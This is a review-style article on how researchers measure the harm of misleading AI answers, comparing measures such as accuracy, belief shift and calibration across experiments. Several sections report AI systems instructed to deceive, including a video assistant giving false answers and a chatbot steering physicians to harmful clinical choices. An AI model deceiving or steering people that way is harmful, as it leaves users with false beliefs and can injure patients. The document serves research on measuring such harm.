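# Choosing outcome measures for the harm done by misleading AI outputs

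## What a misleading output is and what can be measured after it

An outcome measure is the quantity a study records in people to represent the effect of something that happened to them. A drug trial may record deaths, or blood pressure as a proxy for the risk of death. Researchers who study misleading AI answers face the same choice, but agree less about it. After a chatbot gives someone a wrong or slanted answer, researchers can record whether the person makes a wrong decision, how far a belief moves, how sure the person becomes, how long the change lasts, what the person does later, or whether the person checks the answer. These measures often give conflicting results, sometimes within one experiment.

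A misleading output is an AI answer that tends to leave its reader with a false belief, whether or not anyone intended it to. It may contain false statements, or it may mislead by including only some of the relevant facts, as when a chatbot describes the one favourable trial of a food supplement and leaves out nine unfavourable ones.

### Error, deception and persuasion

Misleading outputs overlap with errors, but an error is a fault in the text, and many errors mislead nobody. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 items that the charity Full Fact had fact-checked and that AI had, or may have, generated or altered. They judged 18 of them only narrowly inaccurate, meaning that the false detail left readers with roughly the same understanding as an accurate version would have.

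Definitions of deception usually include a condition on the deceiver, though researchers disagree about what it should be. Ward and colleagues, whose definition *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts, require that one agent intentionally causes another's decision and that the other believes a falsehood. True statements and strategic omissions can both meet this definition. *AI Deception* (2025) requires a signal that induces false beliefs and benefits the signaller. Park and colleagues require only the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and the AI need not have beliefs or goals. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) calls that definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model produced a given answer. The coarseness is an advantage for measuring harm, because a reader ends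 up believing the same falsehood whether a chatbot misleads them by accident or by design.

Persuasion is an attempt to change someone's mind, and it can rely entirely on accurate arguments. The scoring rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) don't count open persuasion, ordinary mistakes or clearly labelled fiction as deception. An ordinary mistake can still be a misleading output, but labelled fiction normally can't be, because the reader knows it is fiction.

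An AI's error rate describes its outputs, and their effect on people can be very different. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models of the 2024 generation on ten medical scenarios. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When members of the public consulted the same models about the same scenarios, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, and the person's final answer included one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A control group using web searches or their own knowledge did better than the people using the models. People left out symptoms when they asked, and they passed over correct suggestions. They can presumably pass over false suggestions too, so an error rate may overstate harm as easily as understate it.

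### From output to harm

A misleading output harms someone only if they see it, believe it, usually still believe it when the time comes to act, act on it, and are worse off as a result. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) makes the central point that an unreliable system does harm only to the extent that people adopt its conclusions or act on its advice.

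Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues used a similar sequence to assess the 112 items. They considered whether a claim creates a substantively false understanding, whether enough people believe it to produce a given consequence, and whether those people have the capacity and motivation to act. Sixty-six items had little or no potential for specific consequences. Seventeen dropped out because they were only narrowly inaccurate, 19 because the topic was inconsequential, 24 because too few people believed them, and six because the believers lacked the means or motive to act. The pattern of why items dropped out is useful, but the proportions are weak evidence about chatbots, because they rest on fact-checkers' judgments about potential and the sample was mostly video and images (two items contained chatbot text).

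| Step | Measures that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Seen | Number of people exposed; the AI's error rate, which belongs to the output |
| Believed | Belief shift, belief switch, weight of advice, calibration, Brier score, discernment |
| Still believed later | Persistence |
| Acted on | Task accuracy, agreement and switch fractions, over-reliance, later choices |
| Loss suffered | Money lost, injury, delayed treatment; experiments almost never reach this far |

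The placing is approximate. Ticking a quiz answer barely counts as an action, and people sometimes act on an answer without forming any belief about it, as when someone pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a form. People also disagree about where harm begins. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues count only objectively verifiable injuries to someone's interests, which excludes a false understanding. Anyone who thinks people have an interest in not being misled will place the harm two or three steps earlier and treat a belief measure as a direct measure of harm.

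Verification means checking an answer against something other than the answer itself. It can interrupt the sequence before a person believes the answer, or between belief and action. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates verification from scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) and from reliance (letting the answer affect the decision). A person can be sceptical and never check, or check and miss the error. All 18 studies in the review examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. Most of the studies therefore recorded whether people followed the AI, but not whether they doubted or checked its answer first.

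### The measures and their formulas

The measures based on right and wrong answers are easiest to understand with a single numerical example. Suppose a woman answers twenty yes-or-no questions alone, then answers each again after seeing an AI's answer.

| AI's answer | Her first answer | Questions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 7 | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 3 |
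| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 0 |

Task accuracy is the number of correct final answers divided by the total number of answers. Hers was 13/20, or 65%. She started at 12/20, so on this measure the AI helped her, although it also led her to abandon two correct answers. For this reason, some studies report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

The agreement fraction is the number of final answers that match the AI's, divided by the total number of answers: 15/20, or 75%. Ten of those fifteen already matched before she saw the AI's answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a weakness of the measure, because coincidental agreement can be mistaken for reliance. The switch fraction avoids this problem by counting only the answers on which she and the AI first disagreed.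 She changed five of those ten to match the AI's, which gives 5/10, or 50%. Neither fraction accounts for whether the AI was right.

Over-reliance is the number of wrong AI answers she accepted divided by the number of wrong AI answers, which here is 5/8, or 63%. But she had already made three of those five mistakes unaided, and researchers differ on whether to count them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes over-reliance in its text as accepting incorrect advice. The formula in its appendix, however, counts only correct first answers that the advice turned incorrect, and divides by all initial disagreements. For the same twenty answers, that gives 2/10, or 20%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) also counts only correct judgments that wrong AI guidance overturned, and reports a rate of about 7%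 among 28 pathology experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Over-reliance rates from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking what each one divides by.

For numerical estimates the usual measure is weight of advice:

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who guesses that a bridge is 200 metres long, hears 300 from an AI and settles on 230 has moved 30 of the 100 metres toward the advice, which gives a weight of advice of 0.3. Zero means no movement, one means full adoption, and a negative value means movement away from the advice. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would turn 0.3 into 3.3. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) adds that it is unstable when the two are close. If the AI had said 202 and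 the person had moved to 210, the result would be 5. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that clipping can hide how strongly the advice influenced people. Studies of advice-taking typically report a mean near 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, but that mean could come from ten people who each move 30% of the way or from three who adopt the advice fully and seven who ignore it.

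*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) defines two measures of change in a belief rated from 0 to 100. Belief shift is a × (belief after − belief before), where a is +1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it, so a positive shift is always movement towards the AI's position. Belief switch is 1 if the person crosses the midpoint of the scale and 0 otherwise. A reader who goes from 20 to 45 on a false claim that the AI supports has a shift of 25 and no switch. Another who goes from 48 to 52 has a shift of only 4, but does switch. A study that records only whether people accepted or rejected the claim would therefore miss the first reader's change, even though it is the larger one.

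Confidence needs its own measures because it can rise when accuracy does not. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's confidence rose after every style of AI advice, including styles that did not make their answers more accurate. Calibration compares how sure people are with how often they are right. Someone who reports 90% confidence on ten answers and gets seven right is overconfident by 20 points. The Brier score is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event or claim turns out true and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, so giving 90% to a true claim scores 0.01 and giving 90% to a false one scores 0.81. A person can be well calibrated without having a good Brier score. Someone who says 50% to every item in a set that is half true is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished true items from false ones, and gets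 a Brier score of 0.25.

Discernment is the share of true claims that people accept minus the share of false claims that they accept. People who accept 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones have a discernment of 50 percentage points, and so do people who accept 90% and 40%. An AI could therefore make people more likely to accept both true and false claims without changing their discernment.

Persistence is the gap between the exposed group and a comparison group at a later date, divided by the gap just after exposure. If belief in a false claim is 60 in the exposed group and 40 in the comparison group just after exposure, and 52 and 44 a month later, persistence is 8/20, or 40%.

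Measuring verification requires two rates, because someone can check a wrong answer without finding the mistake. If a person checks four of an AI's eight wrong answers and finds the mistake in one, the attempt rate is 50% and the success rate among the answers checked is 25%.

### Compared with whom

A difference between answers given before and after an AI output does not by itself show that the output had an effect. People give different answers when asked twice, they think the question over in between, and extreme first answers tend to move back towards the middle. A control group of participants who did not receive the AI output under test shows how much answers would have changed anyway.

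The right comparison depends on the question. Suppose average belief in a false claim rises from 40 to 55 after people talk to a misleading chatbot. Average belief ends at 43 in a group that talks to no AI, 28 in a group that talks to a truthful chatbot, and 51 in a group that reads the same falsehood as static text. Compared with no AI, the misleading chatbot raised belief by 12 points. The gap between the misleading and truthful chatbots is 27 points, 15 of which come from the truthful one lowering belief relative to no AI. Compared with static text, conversation added 4 points. Any of these three figures could correctly be reported as the misleading chatbot's effect.

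Researchers who use a "no AI" control group must also choose what other help that group can use. Bean and colleagues let their control group use whatever they would normally use at home, which tests the chatbot against the realistic alternative. A control group with no help at all would have tested it against what people could do on their own. Jones and colleagues compared conversations with an AI to static hints in one experiment and to human advisers in another. Studies of safeguards often compare people who see a warning with people who do not, which measures the effect of the warning but not how much damage the answers did.

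### Why experiments stop at proxies

Researchers may not cause the harms that matter most just to measure them. For example, an ethics board will not let them randomly assign patients to false advice about chest pain to see how many die. Researchers instead use a proxy, a measure taken in place of the harm of interest, such as a quiz answer, a response to an imagined patient's case, or a slider rating. The participants in the medical study were not ill, but answered as though they had encountered the symptoms at home.

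Consent and debriefing further limit what can be measured. Jones and colleagues told participants beforehand that the study involved some deception and that a full explanation would follow. The explanation protects people, but any belief measured after it is one the researchers have tried to correct. To measure how long a false belief lasts, researchers must either leave people misled for longer or measure the combined effect of the falsehood and its correction. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) notes that studies exposing people to misinformation rarely follow them over time, so little is known about the risk of the exposure itself.

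Records of real incidents can capture actual losses without causing any, but they have no control group. Studies of outputs alone don't measure what happens to people afterward. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which evaluators judged only 31% of 94 ChatGPT responses to self-diagnosis questions correct. The review treats this result as evidence of potential to mislead, since the test did not count misdiagnoses or delayed treatments.

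A proxy is useful to the extent that it tracks the harm, and it often does so only loosely. *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (2025) cites research in which brief exposure to false claims made them seem more accurate, both immediately and a week later, and other research in which exposure did not change behaviour.

### One reader and one false answer

Nadia, a hypothetical patient, takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that grapefruit juice can raise to unsafe levels in the blood. She half remembers this and puts the chance that the juice is safe at 30%. A chatbot tells her it is perfectly safe. She does not open the source link. Her estimate rises to 48%, and when a researcher asks what she will do, she says she will skip the juice.

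Her decision is correct, so she counts as unharmed on task accuracy, and her over-reliance and belief switch are both zero. But her belief has shifted 18 points towards a falsehood, and her Brier score on the claim has worsened from 0.09 to 0.23. A verification measure also records that she failed to check. A week later her belief is at 33, while a comparison group that began at 30 has not moved. Persistence is therefore 3/18, or 17%, and a researcher might reasonably call the effect nearly gone. The following month she accepts a glass of grapefruit juice that she would have refused before she asked the chatbot, and drinks it with no ill effects. A researcher who tracks later behaviour counts her as harmed, but one who tracks injuries does not, and one who stopped after the first day records only that her answer was correct.

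## Wrong explanations given to medical students: task accuracy

Task accuracy, which showed no harm to Nadia, suits questions with one right answer known to the researcher, such as exam questions. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a randomized trial in npj Digital Medicine, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 medical students who had finished their foundational courses but had not begun their main hospital rotations. Each student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. A third of the students saw only the questions. Another third also read a correct AI-generated explanation for each question, and the rest read a misleading one of similar length and format. The researchers designed the misleading explanations to be plausible, often by starting from accurate premises and drawing a wrong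 conclusion.

Students with no explanation answered 21% of the questions correctly, compared with 23% of those given correct explanations and 9% of those given misleading ones, according to *Study* (Solan, 2026), a news report on an early, unedited version of the paper. The gain from correct explanations was not statistically significant, but the loss from misleading ones was. Misleading explanations cut the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) to about 0.36 times the odds for students with no explanation. Teng and colleagues conclude that, for students like these, misleading explanations do more harm than correct ones do good.

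The misleading explanations lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, but this understates how strongly they steered the students. The control group scored only 21% and may have done little better than guessing, which gives 20% on a five-option question, so accuracy could fall by at most 21 points. Solan also reports that 70% of the misleading group's wrong answers were the option the explanation promoted, against 25% in the control group. As a share of all answers, that is about 64% against 20%. So the explanations drew an extra 44 answers in every hundred to the promoted option, and only 12 of those replaced right answers. The other 32 don't affect task accuracy, because the students would have got those questions wrong anyway.

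Whether the 32 matter depends on what the student would do next. All wrong answers count the same in an exam, but in a hospital, a student with a plausible reason for the wrong diagnosis may be less likely to ask a supervisor than a student with no idea. The confidence ratings are consistent with this. Mean confidence on a three-point scale was 1.42 in the control group, 1.90 with correct explanations and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students who read correct explanations were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, while those who read misleading explanations were about equally sure of both.

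The lack of benefit from correct explanations is harder to understand. Students chose the promoted option on about 64% of questions when it was wrong, but chose the right option on only 23% when the explanation supported it. If they had just followed the explanations, the two figures would be close. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less plainly to an answer. The early version also carried a warning that it might contain errors. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, another randomized trial, found that students supported by a language model diagnosed more accurately than both unsupported students and the model alone. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that correct AI help does nothing for medical students.

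### An assistant that turns false in the last round

Correct answers helped far more in an experiment on finding information in videos. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) gave 917 people in the US and UK three rounds of three questions. The topics were the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. In each round, participants could watch three YouTube videos that contained the answers. The videos were under a minute long for some participants and one to five minutes long for others.

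A control group had only the videos. A second group could also question an AI assistant, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to the same videos. A third group had the same assistant, but in the last round the researchers instructed it to give plausible wrong answers, and it did so more than 90% of the time. Participants with the assistant could watch the videos, ask it questions, or do both. The researchers counted a question as "watched" if the person had seen more than half of the segment that answered it.

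| Change in accuracy against the control group, in percentage points | Watched the segment | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest assistant, short videos | +3 | +27 |
| Honest assistant, long videos | +7 | +35 |
| False assistant, short videos | −9 | −29 |
| False assistant, long videos | −5 | −32 |

Averaging over the rounds would hide the losses. Based on the table, someone in the third group who asks the assistant about long videos and never watches them would score about 35 points above the control group in each of the first two rounds and 32 points below it in the third. Their average would be roughly 13 points above the control group, so the assistant would look like a clear improvement even though it gave false answers for a third of the session.

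The two columns also need some care because participants chose whether to watch. Careful people presumably watch more, and would do better with any assistant. The assistant also changed how many people watched. In the control group, 75% of answers came after the person had watched the relevant segment. With an assistant available, only 26% came from watching alone, and 42% came from asking the AI alone. People who watched the relevant part of a long video without any AI were right 86% of the time, while people who skipped the video and used the false assistant were right about 20% of the time. Someone who would have watched the video, but skips it because the false assistant is available, loses about 66 percentage points in accuracy. Neither column shows this loss, because one compares only watchers and the other only non-watchers.

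Other measures from the same experiment would not have revealed the harm. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in every condition. On long videos, people with the false assistant still finished 24% faster than the control group, so judged on efficiency alone, the assistant would have looked like a success. A minority did become suspicious. On short videos, people asked the AI and then checked the video for 16% of answers with the false assistant, compared with 8% with the honest one. Møller and colleagues stress that their result concerns an assistant that had already earned people's trust in two honest rounds. An assistant that was wrong from the start might have done less damage.

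### How the AI's own accuracy enters the result

In both experiments, the researchers chose how often the AI would be wrong. It was wrong every time for the misled medical students, and mainly in one of three rounds for the third video group. A short formula shows how much this choice matters.

Let p be the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of cases in which its advice is right. In those cases, the person accepts the advice and ends up correct at a rate a. In the remaining cases, a share of 1 − p, the advice is wrong and the person ends up correct anyway at a rate o. Every case belongs to one group or the other, so:

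accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·o

In the earlier example of the woman who answered 20 questions, the AI was right on 12 of them. She was right on 10 of those 12 and on 3 of the other 8, so her overall accuracy was 0.60 × 10/12 + 0.40 × 3/8 = 0.65, the same as before.

When a task has only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer is right, so accuracy (o) equals one minus over-reliance. This doesn't hold when there are more options. The misled medical students were right on 9% of questions and chose the option the explanation promoted on 64%. On the remaining 27%, they rejected that option but picked another wrong answer.

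Suppose a company redesigns a tool that helps its staff sort genuine emails from fraudulent ones. After the redesign, staff accept correct advice 80% of the time, up from 70%, but reject wrong advice only 30% of the time, down from 40%.

| AI's accuracy | Staff accuracy before | Staff accuracy after | Over-reliance before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 62.5% | 67.5% | 60%, 70% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 60%, 70% |
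| 40% | 52% | 50% | 60%, 70% |

The staff behave identically in all three rows. Over-reliance rises by 10 points each time, but whether the redesign looks helpful, useless or harmful depends entirely on the AI behind it. After the redesign, staff agree with the AI more often but are no better at telling good advice from bad. They accepted right advice 10 points more often than wrong advice before the redesign (70% against 60%), and they still do (80% against 70%).

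### Used cars

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found almost exactly this pattern among 240 people in Germany and Austria who judged used-car prices. For each of 16 listings, participants saw photographs, specifications, the asking price and a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI would be right on 75% of them.

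Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw two more verdicts, one reached without the specifications and one without the photographs. Half of each group also got written explanations. Between the display with only the overall verdict and the display with all three verdicts and explanations, the rate of following right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%. The rate of overriding wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, so over-reliance rose from 56.2% to 64.6%. Accuracy also rose, from 61.8% to 66.9%, which matches the formula: 0.75 × 0.774 + 0.25 × 0.354 = 0.669.

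When an AI is right three times in four, people can lose up to three points in overriding its wrong advice for each point they gain in following its right advice before their accuracy suffers. These participants lost less than one. Someone who accepted every verdict without looking at the car would have scored 75%, better than any of the four groups, with an over-reliance of 100%. Mishra and colleagues use the term "blind-adherence paradox" for gains of this kind, in which people do better by agreeing more with a fairly good AI and not by judging its advice better.

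The accuracy gain between the plainest and fullest displays is fairly secure. The fall in overriding is less so, because each participant saw only four wrong verdicts, and responses to those did not differ detectably across the four displays. The best clue to what happened comes from the listings on which the two separate verdicts agreed. Showing people the agreement raised their rate of following right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut their rate of overriding wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, although the AI's accuracy was fixed at 75% whether the verdicts agreed or not. When the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict changed almost nothing.

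### How good the AI has to be

The formula also gives a break-even point. If an explanation or display raises accuracy by g points when the AI is right and lowers it by l points when the AI is wrong, it raises overall accuracy only if p is greater than l / (g + l).

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, had 257 medical students choose among five drugs for each of 15 patients, with advice from GPT-4o that was right about 73% of the time. Adding an explanation raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong, for a net gain of 3.3. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study in which primary care physicians and non-experts checked medical images for skin disease with the help of an AI's prediction. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed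 Patient* reports that explanations written by a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong.

| Study | What was added | Gain when AI is right | Loss when AI is wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues | Explanation added to advice | 6.3 | 4.9 | 44% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Separate verdicts and explanations | 9.6 | 8.4 | 47% |
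| Columbia University | Language-model explanation, laypeople | about 13 | about 21 | about 62% |
| Teng and colleagues | Explanation, against none | 2 | 12 | 86% |

These are rough calculations from published averages, and the last is the least reliable. It rests on a two-point gain that isn't statistically significant. If the true gain is zero, an AI would have to be right every time to break even. But the differences between the break-even points explain why studies of similar people can reach opposite conclusions. Khanna and colleagues report a net benefit because their AI's accuracy was well above its break-even point. The medical students in the trial by Teng and colleagues would probably have been less accurate overall with explanations that were right 73% of the time.

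### The case for accuracy

Accuracy doesn't depend on self-reports, which is an advantage when people are about as confident after using a false assistant as after using an honest one. Other researchers can also check the marking. Møller and colleagues had three language models grade the typed answers by majority vote, and the grades agreed almost perfectly with human markers' grades for a sample of 603 answers.

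The odds ratio also puts different experiments on one scale. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that when trainee teachers saw a misleading recommendation before forming their own view, their odds of a correct answer were 0.58 times those of a group without AI. Teachers who formed their own view before seeing the recommendation did not differ significantly from the group without AI. The 0.58 is only loosely comparable with the 0.36 for medical students, since the tasks differed in difficulty and the teachers' groups also differed in how they reviewed their answers.

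The main advantage of accuracy is that it is close to the consequences people care about, since a wrong diagnosis can lead directly to the wrong treatment. Khanna and colleagues assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error, and value their net gain at $1.82 billion a year. Multiplying those figures by a gain of 3.3 percentage points gives about $182 billion, so either their estimate is too low by a factor of a hundred or it rests on some further assumption.

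### Where it falls short

That calculation also charges the same $11,000 for every mistake, and task accuracy has the same weakness. A missed heart attack and a missed case of mild eczema each count as one wrong answer. A separate count of dangerous mistakes gets round this. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, had 225 physicians work through cases with an AI that the researchers had instructed either to help them or to steer them towards harmful choices. The steering cut correct decisions from 83% to 25% and raised harmful ones from 2% to 49%. The rest, which were neither correct nor harmful, went from 15% to 26%. Accuracy alone would have shown a fall of 58 points without revealing that most of it consisted of decisions that could injure a patient. (Expertise gave no clear protection here, whereas physicians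 in the skin disease study held steady against bad advice. A conversation that steers someone step by step may be harder to resist than a single wrong prediction.)

Measuring accuracy also requires an answer key. Exam boards provide one for medical questions, and experts can write one for car prices or classroom decisions, although "correct" then means "what the experts chose". There is no answer key for whether to leave a job or which candidate to vote for. Even where the facts are settled, a chatbot that describes only the one favourable trial of a food supplement may give a reader a badly distorted impression, even though there is no wrong answer to mark.

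The last difficulty is that the experimenter usually picks the share of wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with physicians in Pakistan that planted errors in three of six cases. If each error lowered accuracy on its case by 30 percentage points, overall accuracy would fall by 15 points. With an error in only one of the six cases, it would fall by 5, although the physicians would be just as easy to mislead.

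Researchers can largely avoid this problem by reporting a and o separately, so that readers can substitute the accuracy of the AI they have in mind. The result is only approximate, because people's behaviour can change with the AI's track record. Participants in the car study never learned which verdicts were wrong, so they could not adjust. In ordinary use people sometimes find out, and someone who has caught an AI in several mistakes will probably check its next answer. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong may therefore overstate the overall harm an accurate AI does and understate how readily people accept its rare mistakes.

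## Answers that vary in detail and tone: belief and confidence

Belief ratings can show an effect even when nobody's answer changes, and they work on questions with no answer key. Wu and colleagues used both advantages in an experiment with 304 people in the US. Each person judged 12 factual claims, such as one about the site of the 2016 Summer Olympics, and 12 opinions from an online debating forum. They set a slider between 0 and 100, read an AI answer, and set the slider again with their first position still marked. The slider could not be set to 50, so everyone had to take a side.

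A language model wrote every answer in six versions. Low-detail versions had one source and one fact, while high-detail versions had at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. Both came in three tones: hesitant ("I'm not sure"), neutral, and emphatic ("undoubtedly"). The AI was always right on factual claims, although participants didn't know this. It agreed with participants' opinions half the time.

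The table shows the results for belief switch (whether people changed sides), belief shift (how many points they moved towards the AI's position) and people's own ratings, from 0 to 100, of how much the AI had influenced them.

| Change in the answer | Belief switch | Belief shift | Self-rated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More detail | Odds about 2.4 times as high | About 3.7 points more | 59 to 62 |
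| Neutral instead of hesitant | Odds about 2.1 times as high | 10.6 to 15.6 | 57 to 63 |
| Emphatic instead of hesitant | No detectable change | 10.6 to 13.2 | 57 to 62 |

Someone who recorded only switches would conclude that an emphatic tone makes no difference, but it had about half the effect of a neutral tone on belief shift. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfident wording discourages people from changing sides, but they found only that emphatic answers did not produce detectably more switches than hesitant ones.

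Details such as a second source and a statistic are extra evidence, so a reader whose belief shifts further because of them may be responding sensibly. Tone is the cleaner test of style, because the facts stayed the same while the wording changed.

### Movement against the AI

In 21.0% of trials, people switched to the AI's side. In 28.7% they already agreed with it and became more confident, in 9.0% they still disagreed, but less strongly, and in 22.1% they didn't move the slider. In the remaining 19.3%, they moved away from the AI's position.

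People sometimes moved against the AI's position because they had misread it. After each answer, participants indicated which side they thought the AI had taken, and they were wrong in 9.8% of trials. They moved against its actual position in 75% of those trials, compared with 13% of the others. Contrary movements occurred in 19.3% of trials when measured against the AI's actual position, but in 12.2% when measured against the position participants thought it had taken, so misreading accounts for a little over a third of them. Someone who takes a correct answer to mean its opposite, and follows it, ends up further from the truth because of the AI, but the AI's error rate would not measure this harm.

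Hesitant wording also played a part. People moved against 22.7% of hesitant answers, 17.6% of neutral ones and about 17.5% of emphatic ones. (The paper reports 45.1% for emphatic answers, but its counts give the lower figure.) Some of the other movements against the AI may be noise, since a slip of one point on the slider counts. Wu and colleagues had no control group that set the slider twice without reading an answer, so we can't tell how many people would have drifted anyway. Movements of more than 25 points against the AI were rare.

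A mean shift hides these differences. Suppose 100 people read an answer that supports a false claim, and each moves 10 points towards the claim. Another 100 people read a different version. Sixty of them move 25 points towards the claim, 25 move 20 points away from it, and 15 don't move. The mean shift is 10 points in both groups. If people act on the claim only when they move at least 20 points towards it, the first version leads nobody to act and the second leads 60 people to act. The 25 people who moved away lower the second group's mean, but they don't reduce the harm to the other 60.

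The real data were also uneven. The mean shift on factual claims was 15.4 points, but most shifts were between 0 and 25, and a second, smaller cluster around 50 came from people who had changed sides.

Opposite movements can also cancel across claims. If an AI supports half the claims and opposes the other half, and people follow it by 10 points on each, their ratings rise on one half and fall on the other, so the average change is zero. Belief shift avoids this, but people who move toward the AI's position can still cancel out people who move away from it, so researchers also need to report how many moved in each direction.

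### Deceptive explanations of headlines

Another way to stop movements in opposite directions from cancelling out is to average the size of each change, ignoring its direction. In the example above, that gives 10 points for the first version and 20 for the second. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) used this measure for its best-known result. In the study, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after feedback from an AI, which gave 11,780 observations. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw an explanation. Everyone received a mixture of honest and deceptive feedback. The explanations came from GPT-3, a far weaker model than current ones, although the researchers picked the best of its output.

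Ratings changed more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the rating scale can skew it. A rating of 4 for a true headline can rise by only one point when an honest explanation confirms the headline, but can fall by three when a deceptive one contradicts it. If people already lean towards the truth, deceptive explanations could therefore change ratings more without being more convincing.

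The average ratings after feedback are more informative. They can be worked out from the paper's regression results.

| Feedback from the AI | False headlines | True headlines | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Honest verdict and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Deceptive verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive verdict and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

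Most of the harm came from the wrong verdict, which raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01, compared with an honest verdict. Adding a deceptive explanation moved each rating another 0.25 points in the wrong direction, which was enough for people to find false headlines slightly more credible than true ones. Danry and colleagues report the effects of adding an explanation as 0.32 and −0.72. Those figures are larger because they are interaction terms. Both compare deceptive explanations with honest ones, and the second also compares true headlines with false ones.

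Explanations mattered less for trivia. In a sample of 610 people, participants rated false trivia statements (3.48) well above true ones (2.43) when given only a wrong verdict, and adding an explanation made no detectable difference. Perhaps people knew too little about the trivia to resist the verdict, even without an explanation.

Danry and colleagues also examined whether the explanations were logically valid, meaning that the explanation, if true, would guarantee the verdict. Suppose an AI confirms a headline about a city banning bicycles. "The council's ban took effect on Monday" would guarantee that the headline is true, but "many cyclists ignore red lights" would not. For false headlines, ratings averaged 2.58 after valid deceptive explanations, 2.35 after invalid ones, and 2.39 after a wrong verdict with no explanation. Invalid explanations therefore apparently neither strengthened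 nor weakened the verdict's effect. The paper's coefficient for validity is −0.35, which again includes a comparison with honest explanations. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

### Confidence and accuracy moving separately

A belief slider combines what people think with how sure they are. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, recorded the two separately. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. The students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation of it. The explanation was either a written argument or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

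| Stage | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which did not improve accuracy further. When the AI had wrongly contradicted someone's first answer, accuracy was 34% both before and after the explanation, so the extra confidence did not come from catching the AI's mistakes.

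The rise in confidence is small, though, and may not be due to the explanations. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, and nobody took a third look at a puzzle without an explanation, so the third look alone might have made people more confident.

In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, explanations clearly helped. Eighty students answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Students who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw explanations written by a language model scored 72.5%. The students who saw explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers (89% against 63%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (48% against 28%). A written explanation may be easier to check against a written argument than against a pattern of shapes.

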